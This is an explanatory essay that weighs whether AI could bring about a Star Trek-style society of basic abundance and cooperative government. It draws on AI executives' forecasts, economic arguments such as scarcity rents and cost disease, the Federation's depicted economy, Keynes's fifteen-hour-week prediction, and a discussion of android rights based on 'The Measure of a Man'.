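# Star Trek-style post-scarcity futures with AI: are abundance and cooperative government plausible?

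## What a post-scarcity future would require

In a post-scarcity society, machines produce so much, with so little human work, that nobody has to earn a living to live well. The most familiar example is Star Trek's United Federation of Planets, an alliance of worlds whose citizens can count on having food, shelter and medicine and settle most of their disputes by talking. Several heads of large artificial intelligence (AI) companies now say their products are likely to lead to something close to this, or at least could.

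### The claim and its critics

The entrepreneur Elon Musk made the boldest version of the claim on 29 September 2026, when he told reporters at the White House, beside President Trump, that by far the most likely outcome was an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income". Musk had already used the second phrase in 2023, without explaining how such an income differs from a basic one, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. He also promised everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present had, himself included. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called back, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*. Musk replied that jobs have always changed, and recalled the buildings full of people who once worked out bank interest by hand. He didn't explain how people without wages would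 get the care, which was what the reporter wanted to know.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, attaches more conditions. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With both, and with good governance, which he adds in parentheses, he wrote that people could in theory have anything else. A 2026 note by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sounds more guarded about machines doing all the work. TechRadar quoted it in the headline *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*.

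In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of "radical abundance" after a turbulent decade, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. In July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that resources might stop limiting human progress. He asked which economic models would let everyone thrive in a "post-scarcity world" but left the question open, adding that technologists should not settle it alone.

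A Star Trek-style future requires democracy and peace as well as better health and less poverty. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that AI favours health and the relief of poverty almost by its nature. He saw "no strong reason" to think it also favours democracy and peace, because a technology that helps in a conflict can help either side.

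In TechRadar's *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream* (July 2026), the columnist Lance Ulanoff replied to Musk that the world's resources and energy are limited, and that AI does not change this and consumes a great deal of both. This is true, but it rules out only unlimited abundance, and a finite planet may still be able to feed and house everyone.

A different objection concerns timing. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on what AI will be able to do, but they think it extremely unlikely that advanced economies will grow by more than 10 per cent a year in the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. Over fifteen years, growth of 4.5 per cent a year roughly doubles an economy, while 10 per cent quadruples it. A doubling would be enormous by recent standards, but people would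 still earn wages and pay rent and prices for goods.

The idea has nonetheless reached official documents. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, said that some industry observers foresee a "post-scarcity economy" and that critics think such expectations may be overstated.

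### Two meanings of post-scarcity

Economists use "scarcity" to mean that people's wants are unlimited but the resources for meeting them are limited, so using land, energy or an hour of someone's time for one purpose takes it away from another. A country with full shops and no shortages can therefore still have scarcity.

"Post-scarcity" can mean either basic abundance or full post-scarcity. Basic abundance means that everyone has enough food, housing, energy and health care, whether or not they work. Full post-scarcity means that nobody has to ration any good by price, queue or rank.

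Automation could make some goods abundant, but not others. If more people want bread, bakers can bake more, and with cheap enough grain, energy and machinery they could bake enough for everybody. But a particular beach may have room for only about forty houses, and robots can't add another without spoiling what the existing owners paid for, so someone has to decide who lives there. Altman made a similar distinction in *Three Observations* (February 2025), where he expected the prices of many goods to fall dramatically and the prices of luxury goods and land to rise, perhaps even more dramatically. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends the point from land to status, provenance and human contact, which become relatively more expensive as the cost of carrying out a task approaches zero. Full post-scarcity therefore looks out of reach on almost any forecast, but basic abundance does not,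 so it is the version worth testing.

Much of the optimism rests on marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit of something. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) notes in *AI and the Economy* that training an AI model is very expensive, but serving one more user costs little. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains why this does not mean that whatever AI touches will end up nearly free to everyone. Suppose a household spends 400 a month on goods and 600 on rent. Machines cut the cost of the goods to 100, so the household has 300 to spare, as do its neighbours. If they all use the money to bid for the same flats near the centre of town, where nobody can build more, rents may climb until the landlords have collected most of the saving. Economists call such income, earned by owning something whose supply cannot grow, a scarcity rent.

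In the model of *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, rents on scarce property rise only if automation leaves real resources free after people respond to lower prices by buying more of the cheap goods. How well a person does then depends on their income and how much of that property they own. The paper's numbers come from simulations, so they illustrate what could happen but don't estimate the size of the effect in any actual city.

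Ownership also affects how much people earn. The labour share is the part of national income paid as wages, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, land and firms. Suppose a country earns 100 and pays 60 of it in wages, so its labour share is 60 per cent. If machines doubled the country's income to 200 while total wages fell to 40, the labour share would drop to 20 per cent, and people who lived on wages alone would be poorer. This example shows only that total output can rise while an ordinary person's income falls. Economists disagree about whether automation would push wages that way.

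### Six assumptions

The Star Trek outcome, then, is basic abundance together with peaceful and fairly equal self-government. To get there from capable AI, six things have to be true:

1. Machines can make the physical goods and services people use, and not only software.
2. The savings reach the things people need.
3. People without wages have a secure claim on what the machines produce.
4. Political power stays widely spread when the economy no longer needs most people's labour.
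5. AI systems do what people broadly want.
6. People who have enough choose cooperation over rivalry.

Altman's essays describe a route to the first. People build the first million humanoid robots with conventional manufacturing, and those robots then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. If robots could ever run this whole process themselves, production would be limited by materials, energy and land rather than labour. Amodei has come to see something like this as more plausible. In 2024 he expected people to keep an advantage in the physical world for a significant time. By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he thought that physical jobs might protect workers for a while but probably not for long, since powerful AI would speed up the design of robots and then control them.

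Goods can be cheap to produce and still not reach the people who need them most, which is why assumption 2 is separate. Amodei points out that developing a cure for a disease is not the same as eradicating it. He compares output per head of about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa with about $75,000 in the United States, and lists corruption and weak institutions among the obstacles that intelligence alone may not remove. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He is "hopeful, though not confident" about economic growth there. In rich countries, the more likely obstacle is the price of land, as in the rent example. Housing is a basic need, and land accounts for a good part of its price.

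The reporter at the White House had pointed to assumption 3. American health care shows that even now a country can have a large medical industry and still leave many people without a claim on its services. Americans spent $14,775 per person on health care in 2024, Stanciuc notes, almost twice the average of comparable rich countries, yet about 26.7 million of them went all of 2025 without health insurance.

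People's access to the abundance would have to be secure. *The Adolescence of Technology* suggests that companies keep paying employees long after they stop being useful to the company, and that rich people give away more of their fortunes. Both would help, but only for as long as the givers were willing to continue. Progressive taxation, which Amodei also proposes, is more secure because it is required by law, though the law protects people only while they have the power to keep it in force.

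On assumption 4, Amodei argues that democracy has always been backed by economic need, because the people in charge depend on the population to keep the economy running. Workers can strike, and a government that lives on taxes has reason to care whether its taxpayers prosper. If labour were no longer needed, people could still vote, but they would lose the economic leverage behind their votes. Wealth is also becoming more concentrated. John D. Rockefeller, the richest industrialist of America's Gilded Age, had a fortune of about 2 per cent of the country's annual output. The same share in January 2026 would have been about $600 billion, and Amodei put Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion, before most of AI's economic effect had arrived. Altman shares at least the general worry, writing in *Three Observations* that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed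 up".

Retired people, however, do not work, yet politicians in many democracies court them eagerly. Votes, courts and habits evidently give people some influence even when they cannot threaten to strike. But these democracies still depend on other people's work, and nobody knows how well their institutions would hold up if hardly anyone's work mattered. The argument therefore shows that there is a risk, but not that the risk is large.

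Assumption 5 is about alignment, which has two meanings. In the narrow sense, an AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developer or user intends. In the broad sense, it is aligned if it pursues what is good for people in general. Altman has the broad sense in mind when he asks for systems that act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed, which serves a person's impulse to keep scrolling at the expense of what that person would prefer on reflection. The economist Daron Acemoglu questions who "we" are. When people complain that AI models do not share human objectives, he asks, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" (quoted in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). The Star Trek outcome needs alignment in the broad sense, because a system that perfectly obeyed one company or ruler would be aligned in the narrow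 sense but could make all the other assumptions fail.

Even if all of that works out, people may still fight. Amodei recalls that at the start of the twentieth century many thought war was behind them, and he calls the historical link from prosperity to democracy and peace "very loose". One source of conflict is competition for goods that are valuable because others cannot have them, which more output does not relieve. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts a whole tier of the economy devoted to status games, in which people pay for human labour because it is scarce. Such rivalry can be harmless, as in sport, but it can also be over who rules. Amodei does think that basic intuitions about fairness and cooperation add up over time in a way that destructive impulses do not, but this is a hope about human nature, on which AI developers have no special expertise.

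### What AI can do now, and where to look for evidence

As of December 2026, AI is strongest at work that people do on a computer. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that models could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He reported similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Physical production lags well behind. No robots run Altman's chain from mine to factory on their own, and people still build houses and staff hospital wards. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread disruption to the labour market as of July.

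No society has ever met all six conditions, so neither today's economy nor history can settle the matter. Someone who gave each condition a four-in-five chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of meeting all six at about one in four. But the conditions are probably not independent. People who lost their political power (assumption 4) would struggle to defend their income (assumption 3), and well-aligned AI might make several of the other conditions easier to meet. The calculation is useful mainly as a warning that the whole outcome can be unlikely even when each condition is likely.

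The existing precedents are places and experiments in which one or two of the conditions held, or nearly did. Some governments live largely on oil revenue and need little from their citizens' work, which makes them a rough stand-in for a state funded by the output of machines. The kibbutzim, Israel's collective farms, promised members a living and still needed someone to do the chores. Assumption 5 has no precedent, because nobody has yet shared a country with machines more capable than people at everything, so the evidence consists of written scenarios and trials of present-day systems. The comparisons are imperfect because oil-funded governments still need people to staff their police, whereas AI might one day do that work, and because kibbutz members who disliked the arrangement could leave.

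## The Federation: what Star Trek shows and what it leaves out

Star Trek's writers decide what happens in the Federation, so the show cannot prove that a society without want would work. But they describe the Federation in enough detail to check for gaps. If its wealth or peace depends on something the writers never explain, anyone who expects AI to produce a similar society has to explain it.

The television writer Gene Roddenberry created the original series, which began in 1966 and follows Captain James Kirk's starship Enterprise in the twenty-third century. Most of what viewers know about the economy comes from three sequels set about a century later. *The Next Generation* follows Captain Jean-Luc Picard on a later Enterprise, *Deep Space Nine* is set on a space station, and *Voyager* is about a ship lost far from home.

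### Money, work and property

Roddenberry told his scriptwriters that the Federation has no money (Cordone, 2011, *A Look at Money in Star Trek*). The scripts mostly follow this rule for humans from Earth. In the film *The Voyage Home*, Kirk travels back to San francisco in 1986 and can't pay for dinner. When his companion asks sarcastically whether they have no money in the twenty-third century, he says, "Well, we don't." In "The Neutral Zone", an episode of *The Next Generation*, Picard's crew revive a twentieth-century financier, Ralph Offenhouse, who wants to know how his investments have done. Picard tells him that hunger and want are gone and that the challenge now is to improve himself. In the film *First Contact*, Picard says, "We work to better ourselves and the rest of Humanity."

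The replicator makes this possible by turning energy into food, drink, clothes or tools on request. A character in *Voyager* says money ended in the late twenty-second century, when a "New World Economy" took shape, but nobody explains what that was. In *Deep Space Nine*, a young human, Jake Sisko, defends the philosophy of self-improvement to a friend from the Ferengi, an alien people devoted to profit. When the friend asks what it means, Jake hesitates, then says it means "we don't need money!"

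Plenty of scenes contradict the no-money rule. Kirk is authorized to pay miners for crystals, a bartender on a Federation station haggles in "credits", and officers of Starfleet, the Federation's navy and exploration service, gamble with bars of a precious metal called latinum. Cordone's best guess is that Starfleet does without money while the Federation uses it, though she admits that the evidence conflicts. According to BreezeWiki's copy of the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha, Ronald D. Moore, who wrote for *The Next Generation* and co-wrote *First Contact*, called the rule "a bunch of hooey".

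Some of the contradictions are slips, but others involve things a replicator can't supply. Starship engines need a mineral called dilithium, and in the later series *Discovery* a dilithium disaster breaks up much of the Federation. Picard's family has a vineyard in France, and Jake's grandfather runs a restaurant in New Orleans. Rick Webb, quoted in Slate (2013), took these as proof that land is still private property, though Slate's columnist thought his account of the Federation's economy was not quite right. If Webb is right about the land, the scripts never explain how someone born without a vineyard could get one. A starship also has only one captain, and ambitious officers compete hard for the job.

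The Federation therefore has basic abundance, at least on Earth, but falls well short of full post-scarcity. Even basic abundance may not reach every member world. Bill Wolkoff, a writer on the series *Strange New Worlds*, told Inverse that most Federation worlds are post-scarcity but that nobody knows whether all of them have ended hunger and poverty.

### How Earth got there

Memory Alpha describes the Federation as a union of partly self-governing worlds under one central government, founded on principles including liberty, equality and peace. It has elections and a president, but viewers see very little of either. In Women at Warp's *How does the Federation Economy Work?* (2024), a podcast discussion, the literary researcher Martine Ræstad noted that most of the politics on screen is diplomacy with outsiders. Another guest, Manu Saadia, who wrote a book on the Federation's economy, wondered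 what purpose politics would serve, since most of it is disputes over who gets what. The vineyard and the dilithium suggest there would still be plenty to dispute. The scripts rarely show citizens settling such a question, or voting out a government that settled it badly, so they are almost no help in judging the assumption that power stays widely spread.

In Star Trek's history, Earth goes through a devastating world war. In 2063, after the war, an inventor called Zefram Cochrane flies humanity's first faster-than-light ship, which he built to get rich. The flight attracts the Vulcans, an alien people, who land and make contact. In *First Contact*, a member of Picard's crew tells Cochrane that this meeting will unite humanity, because people will realise they are not alone.

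Rottinghaus, Pluretti and Sutko (2016), in *The End of Material Scarcity*, point out that in Star Trek human values change several hundred years before the replicator appears. Cooperation came first, so abundance can't have caused it. First contact doesn't explain the change well either, since discovering powerful neighbours could just as easily have started an arms race. On a 2015 panel about the economics of Star Trek, the journalist Annalee Newitz summarised the story as one in which humanity doesn't evolve but is colonised by Vulcans (Equitable Growth, *Trekonomics Panel at New York Comic Con*, 2015).

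Other peoples in the story have replicators but behave differently from the Federation. The Ferengi use them to make bigger profits. The Cardassians, a military empire, have them and still occupy a neighbouring planet, Bajor, and strip it of its ores. So even in the fiction, the same machine can exist alongside sharing, commerce or conquest.

Ræstad found it odd that Picard's speech to Offenhouse hardly mentions any physical change. Picard talks about people who no longer feel greed or the need for possessions, as though the achievement were a new kind of person. In the dialogue reproduced in *Star Trek, a humanist communist manifesto for our times* (Varoufakis, 2025), Offenhouse replies that it was never about possessions but about the power to control your own life. Picard calls that kind of control an illusion. Offenhouse answers that he is standing there, which is a fair point, since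 he is alive three centuries after his death because of arrangements he made. Picard's explanation of why nobody needs to be rich leaves out who holds power.

### Saadia's reading

Saadia's *Trekonomics* (2016) is the best-known attempt to analyze the Federation's economy. He argues that abundance is a political choice as well as a technical achievement, because the replicator matters less than the decision about who may use it. A replicated meal costs almost nothing to make, but a society can still charge for it, as the Ferengi do, or it can treat the replicator as a public good that anyone may use for free.

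Saadia (2016), in *Star Trek Knew 50 Years Ago That Robots Would Take All of Our Jobs*, gives the web, Wikipedia and the satellite navigation system GPS as real examples. GPS cost American taxpayers about $1 billion a year and served some 3 billion receivers, or about 33 cents per receiver, and one more receiver adds nothing to the cost. All three are good examples of free public goods, but they supply information, which is unusually easy to share. A second person can use the same GPS signal but can't eat the same dinner. The examples show that governments and volunteers will sometimes give away what costs nothing to copy, but not that anybody would give away houses.

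In Saadia's account, reputation replaces wages as the reward for effort. His model is science, especially mathematics, where a person needs only a blackboard and colleagues judge the result. He describes the competition as polite but merciless, and performance anxiety as a common illness. On the 2015 panel he compared the world of Starfleet to a cross between the MIT faculty club and the Red Cross, and said that as a boy he had felt for Wesley Crusher, the gifted teenager on Picard's ship who has to become what the adults want. He thinks most Federation citizens stay out of the competition and live comfortable, less interesting lives.

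Saadia also suggests why such people might get along. He cites research showing that the stress of poverty affects children's brain development, and infers that people who grew up without fear of want would be calmer and less petty. This is the closest he comes to explaining how abundance would lead to cooperation, and it is partly plausible, since people who aren't frightened about the rent may well quarrel less. But calm people can still want the same piece of land or disagree about God, and the research on childhood poverty doesn't show how they would settle those disputes.

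Saadia expects no faster-than-light travel, sees no economic reason to explore the stars, and writes that for a long while "there is no future but on Earth". Without starships, humanity can't be united by meeting the Vulcans, as it is in Star Trek. Saadia relies on politics instead, calling for worldwide redistribution of wealth and for local democratic institutions to carry it out. In *Can We Live Long and Prosper?*, a review of Saadia's book, Holland asks whether good government must come first if it is needed to make replicators free. He found almost nothing in the book about the transition. He was more impressed by its calculation that even 1 per cent annual growth would multiply an average worker's output at least sixteenfold by 2325.

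### Nurses, chores and the price of energy

The economist Paul Krugman, who sat on the same panel, said that a replicator can make any physical object you want, but Americans spend only about 30 per cent of their income on goods and 70 per cent on services. He said the country has hardly any farmers left and fewer and fewer factory workers, but "lots and lots of nurses". A replicator could make soup for a patient but couldn't help the patient get out of bed. Services like nursing also tend to become more expensive relative to goods as manufacturing improves, which economists call cost disease.

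Another panellist, the economist Brad DeLong, was more hopeful. Rich countries already have a good part of the abundance that the replicator provides. For most of history, nearly everyone farmed and was hungry. In the United States, about 1 per cent of workers now grow the essential food, and by DeLong's count about three times as many work in health care to offset the effects of overeating. Manufacturing also needs a shrinking share of workers.

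DeLong and Krugman can both be right. DeLong's evidence even supports Krugman's argument, because people who spend less on food have more to spend on care and schooling. Neither would say that scarcity is over. DeLong estimated that in 2015 about 700 million of the world's 7.2 billion people were approaching post-scarcity, while 2 billion lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had. He observed that people in Lima worked at least as hard as New Yorkers but were about an eighth as rich. The world had known how to grow cheap food for decades, but that had not been enough to give everyone access to it.

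DeLong also had an answer to the worry about status. He admitted that the memory of a humiliating meeting at the US Treasury in 1995 still hurt, but said that it hurt much less than watching your children starve. Rich New Yorkers compete for the apartment with the better view of Central Park, but none of them worries about the next meal. Krugman agreed that whether one is the third-best or the fifteenth-best trade economist in the world matters only to one's ego. People still compete for positional goods under abundance, but losing does them less harm. This argument is strong when the prize is a view or a title, but weaker when it is control over other people, which was Offenhouse's point.

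The economist Robin Hanson was much harsher in *Star Trek As Fantasy*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson noted that humans in the Federation still do useful work that machines apparently can't do better, such as building starships, running mines and repairing engines. Somebody has to decide who does what, and Saadia rules out prices without saying clearly what replaces them. Hanson argued that prestige would be a bad substitute, because academic life already runs on it and the results are poor. Academics choose problems that show off their ability and neglect important ones that don't. It is also hard to believe that anyone would clean sewers as the best available route to fame. Saadia's answer is civic duty, but neither Hanson nor Holland is persuaded. Holland doubts that people would wait tables for pleasure and mentions the aching joints after a restaurant shift.

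Hanson's objection works against the Federation as the scripts depict it, but it is weaker against a fully automated future, where machines would clean the sewers and nobody would need to recruit volunteers. People would still have to decide how to divide up energy, land and the machines' time. Fred Roeder, whom Econlib quoted in 2017, argued that without a price for energy the Federation would have to ration it and force people into particular jobs. Forced work doesn't follow if robots do the jobs, but Star Trek does depict rationing. When the crew of *Voyager* run short of energy, they ration replicator use and soon trade the rations among themselves like money.

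### Where the harmony comes from

Akiva Malamet argued in a 2024 Econlib essay that the Federation keeps the peace partly because its citizens think alike. Nearly all of them seem to be secular humanists with the same tastes and manners, so the questions that divide real societies rarely come up. When they do, the Federation is less tolerant than its reputation suggests. It turns hostile to the Maquis, settlers who want to break away, and it uproots colonists with spiritual ties to their land. Planets are still scarce despite replicators, so territory is still worth fighting over. Malamet also thinks abundance removes one reason to get along with neighbours, because a self-sufficient society has little need to trade.

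The point about trade is debatable. A reader, Warren Platts, commented under the essay that the first great age of free trade did not prevent the First World War. Malamet's main criticism is harder to answer, because a plan for peace that works only among people who already agree would do little for a country with several religions and two angry political parties.

Starfleet officers also get along because producers required it. Chris Black, who wrote for the series *Enterprise*, told the 2015 panel that producers had instructed the writers not to let the officers bicker. He recalled that when a producer said, "They're Starfleet officers, they get along," he replied that in that case there was no scene. He estimated that the rule removed 90 per cent of the drama. The friendliness on the bridge therefore doesn't show how the writers thought people would behave in conditions of plenty.

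### Can the machines be wronged?

Most of the AI in Star Trek is a tool. The ship's computer understands speech, answers questions and helps run the ship. The crew routinely give it orders without saying please or wondering whether it minds.

In "The Measure of a Man" (1989), a scientist, Bruce Maddox, wants to take apart Data, the android officer on Picard's ship, to learn how to build more like him. Data refuses and tries to resign, but Maddox replies that Data is Starfleet's property and has no right to. At the hearing, the ship's first officer, who has to argue Maddox's side, switches Data off in front of the judge. Picard, who is defending Data, thinks he is losing until Guinan, who runs the ship's bar, reminds him that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" who "do the dirty work". According to DeCandido's (2011) *Star Trek* rewatch, this conversation leads Picard to see that "property"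 is a euphemism for "slaves".

Back in court, Picard widens the argument from Data to all the androids Maddox hopes to build. Maddox has said that a sentient being needs intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Picard gets him to concede that Data is intelligent, makes a good case that Data is self-aware, then asks what Data would be if he were even slightly conscious. Neither Maddox nor the judge knows, and the judge rules that Data has the freedom to choose.

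Krugman came to the same problem from economics. If replicators can't provide services, perhaps robots could, but robots that did everything people want would have to be very intelligent, and then it becomes "very hard to tell the difference between servitors and slaves". The argument has four steps:

1. Machines need something like human intelligence to nurse, teach and cook as well as people do.
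2. Machines with that much intelligence may have interests of their own, so that their lives can go well or badly for them.
3. If they do, forcing them to work wrongs them.
4. A society that lives on such work is not egalitarian, however equal its human members are.

The second step is the doubtful one. Intelligence and the capacity to suffer go together in humans, but they may not in machines. The ship's computer, though fictional, seems to be intelligent without being able to suffer. One reply, then, is to build only machines that have no interests to harm. A dishwasher has none, so running it twice a day does it no wrong. If a robot nurse could be like the dishwasher in this way, the argument would fail.

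It is hard to know whether a machine is just equipment. Maddox was sure that Data was, and his research programme depended on it. A company with a million robots to rent out would have a similar reason to conclude that they feel nothing. One could instead design machines that have interests but love to serve. They wouldn't suffer, yet many people would be appalled by parents who raised a child to love servitude. A defender could say that the child had other lives open to it, whereas the robot never had any other wishes to suppress. I find it hard to say who is right. Krugman mentioned another possibility from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds look after everyone with so little effort that they barely notice.

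The other reply is to give the machines rights. Data wins the right to refuse, but if every robot nurse had it too, the hospital could no longer count on its nurses. They might agree to work in return for energy or time of their own, and humans would then enjoy basic abundance only if the robots produced more than they wanted to keep. Voting would also be difficult, because anyone who could copy a robot could create extra voters. Rights also need enforcing. In a later episode, "The Offspring", Data builds a daughter, and an admiral arrives to take her away even though androids have recognised rights by then, according to Tor.com's *Star Trek* rewatch (2012). In *Voyager*, the question of whether an artificial person is property comes up again over the ship's holographic doctor.

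A society could combine the two replies, using tools for nearly all the work and giving rights to the few machines that might be people. For a long time the Federation does roughly this, which is easy while Data is almost the only one of his kind. But in the first season of *Picard* (2020), the Federation has a workforce of synthetic people building ships for a rescue mission. It then bans them, and the mission collapses. In a conversation with Saadia, the novelist Una McCormack asked what these workers had been doing that a replicator could not (McCormack and Saadia, 2023).

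## Keynes's forecast of the fifteen-hour week

In 1930, 36 years before the first episode of Star Trek, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in rich countries would one day stop having to worry about money. *Star Trek's Federation* (Grech and Grech, 2015) compares Keynes's essay with Picard's speeches and concludes that the Federation is the kind of society Keynes had in mind. But Keynes was writing about real countries and gave a date, so readers can check his forecast.

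### What Keynes predicted

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes looked past the slump that had just begun to the next hundred years. He thought technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year and the stock of machines and buildings might grow by 2 per cent a year. Over a century, this would make living standards in "progressive countries" between four and eight times as high, which requires average growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He suggested that mankind might solve its economic problem within the century, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population.

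He then distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above others. Keynes admitted that relative needs may be insatiable, but he expected people to eventually meet their absolute needs and prefer to spend their energy on something other than earning. They would share out the remaining work, and "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would keep them from getting restless. Once society no longer needed to accumulate capital, people would stop admiring those who accumulated it and come to see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity".

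Keynes's prediction about money isn't due yet, because he wrote that avarice would have to remain useful for "at least another hundred years". Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, sees only glimpses of the change so far. The other two predictions are nearly due.

### Income and hours since 1930

Keynes was right about growth. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2022) found in *The 15-Hour Week* that British output per head, adjusted for inflation, was 5.15 times as high in 2011 as in 1931. In the United States, output per head in 1930 was roughly $8,800 in 2017 prices, based on total output of about $1,090 billion (FRED, *Real Gross Domestic Product*, 2025) and a population of some 124 million. By early 2025 it was $68,869 (*US Real GDP Per Capita*), 7.8 times as much, or 7 times the level of 1929, before the slump. Keynes had made his forecast on the condition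 that there would be no major wars or large increase in population, but his growth forecast came true despite a world war and a rise in world population from 2 billion to 8 billion.

Keynes was wrong about the working week. A fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year. British men worked 2,500 hours in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011. If their hours keep falling at that pace, they will reach 780 around 2140. Americans worked 1,796 hours in 2024, or about 35 a week, according to OECD data in BambooHR's *What Are the Average Working Hours Around the World?* American hours have fallen by 43 per cent since 1870, but most of the fall came before the middle of the twentieth century, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *The Decline of Working Hours, in the Long Run and Recently* (2023). These figures are also per worker. Hours per person have moved differently because many more women now have paid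 jobs, according to Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020).

The verdict on Keynes's forecast changes if one counts hours over a whole life. A twenty-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011. Crafts worked out what Keynes might have forecast for a lifetime, assuming a 780-hour year, retirement at 65 and the modest gains in life expectancy that experts predicted in the 1930s.

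| Expected waking hours of a man aged 20 | 1931 | 2011 | 2011, Keynes-type forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 106,100 | 79,175 | 35,233 |
| Unpaid work at home | 12,183 | 44,496 | 13,025 |
| Leisure | 156,969 | 223,463 | 245,695 |

Time outside paid work rose by 58 per cent, more than the forecast 53 per cent. Leisure alone rose by 42 per cent, less than the forecast 56 per cent, because men now do far more unpaid work at home. About 10 per cent of married women had jobs in 1931, and Keynes could hardly have foreseen that nearly half would by 1971. The figure for men's housework in 1931 is an educated guess, but Crafts also tried higher and lower figures, and leisure fell short of the forecast each time.

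The 58 per cent figure supports Keynes's forecast less than it appears to. Of the roughly 99,000 hours that men gained outside paid work, about 72,000 came from living longer and only 27,000 from working less. A man in 2011 could still expect to do more than twice as much paid work over his lifetime as in the Keynes-type forecast. The table also covers only men. American women worked about four hours a week more than men, counting unpaid work, both in the early 1900s and in the most recent decade, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men*.

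### Why people still work so much

By 2011, people in Britain could have worked fifteen hours a week and still had a little over twice the income of 1931. Output per head had risen about fivefold over that period while men's hours had fallen by a quarter, so output per hour had risen roughly sevenfold, if men's hours were typical of everyone's. But a fifteen-hour week would have meant living on about 42 per cent of the income they actually had, and hardly anyone chose that.

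One explanation is that people kept finding new things to want. Someone content with twice a 1931 income would still have wanted antibiotics and a television. Real consumption per person in Britain rose 4.7-fold between 1931 and 2011, almost as much as output. That fits the explanation, but so would almost any increase in spending, which makes the explanation hard to prove wrong. Higher wages also let people afford more time off, but they make each hour off cost more in lost pay. Keynes seems to have expected the first effect to be much stronger.

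Keynes's concept of relative needs offers a more specific answer. In the 1970s the economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term positional goods, compared the competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Suppose a hundred families want the ten houses nearest a good school. If every family works five extra hours a week and bids the money, the same ten families may well get the houses, and all hundred will have lost five hours a week. Bibow adds that people can get caught in this competition because they don't want to be left behind, even if they have no desire to feel superior.

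Rivalry of this kind probably matters, but it can't fully explain working hours, which moved very differently in different rich countries. Between 1985 and 2016, average hours per worker fell by 18 per cent in Japan and 16 per cent in Germany, but by only 4 per cent in Britain and 3 per cent in the United States, according to the OECD figures in JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026). Growth in part-time work may account for some of the difference, since the figures include part-timers. The Japanese and the Germans probably didn't stop caring what their neighbours had, so laws and union agreements are a likelier cause. By reducing everyone's hours together, these also address Hirsch's problem that a family cutting its hours alone falls behind in the bidding for houses.

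Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that working hours stopped falling after the 1980s because the well-off took most of the productivity gains. That timing fits neither the United States nor Britain. American hours levelled off about three decades earlier, while British men's hours barely moved in the 1980s but then fell by 10 per cent between 1991 and 2011. The people who gained least also don't work the longest. In British time diaries that Crafts used, men with little education did 356 minutes of paid work a day in 1974 and 318 in 2014, while highly educated men went from 320 to 332. Some of the fall among less educated men may reflect men who couldn't find jobs. Inequality could still affect the hours of high earners, for whom an extra hour of work now pays a great deal.

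Perhaps educated men work more because they like it. Keynes expected people to want some work, and Bibow doubts that Keynes suffered much while writing his most famous book. But people don't seem to dread leisure either. British men's holidays grew from 2.2 weeks a year to 5.8. Keynes feared that leisure might cause a general "nervous breakdown", yet surveys from 2011 to 2015 found British people more satisfied with their lives at 65 and 70 than at any age between 20 and 65.

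Crafts's explanation is that people work long weeks in middle age to pay for long retirements. A man of 65 could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and another 18.3 in 2011, so by 2011 he needed about 1.6 times as much saved to live equally well. This explains some of the British record, but it can't easily explain why Germans, who also have to pay for old age, cut their hours so much further.

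### Cost disease

Another obstacle is cost disease, in which the price of services like nursing rises relative to other prices. The economist William Baumol described it in the 1960s.

Suppose that an hour of work produces either one household good or one hour of care, and that everyone earns £10 an hour. A good and an hour of care then each cost £10. A household that wants 20 of each a week has to work 40 hours.

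Now suppose that machines let a factory worker make ten goods an hour, and the price of a good stays at £10. Factory wages rise to £100 an hour. Care homes have to pay £100 too, or their nurses will leave for the factories. But a nurse still provides one hour of care in an hour, so the price of an hour's care rises to £100. The household can now earn its 20 goods in 2 hours but still needs 20 hours to earn its care. Its working week falls from 40 hours to 22, and care goes from half of its spending to 91 per cent. Even if goods became free, the household would still have to work 20 hours a week to pay for care.

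Nobody who earns a wage is worse off in this example, since an hour's work still buys an hour of care. But a pensioner on a fixed £400 a week, who used to buy 20 goods and 20 hours of care, can now buy only 2 hours of care with the same 20 goods. Cost disease therefore matters a great deal to anyone who expects machines to replace wages with some other income.

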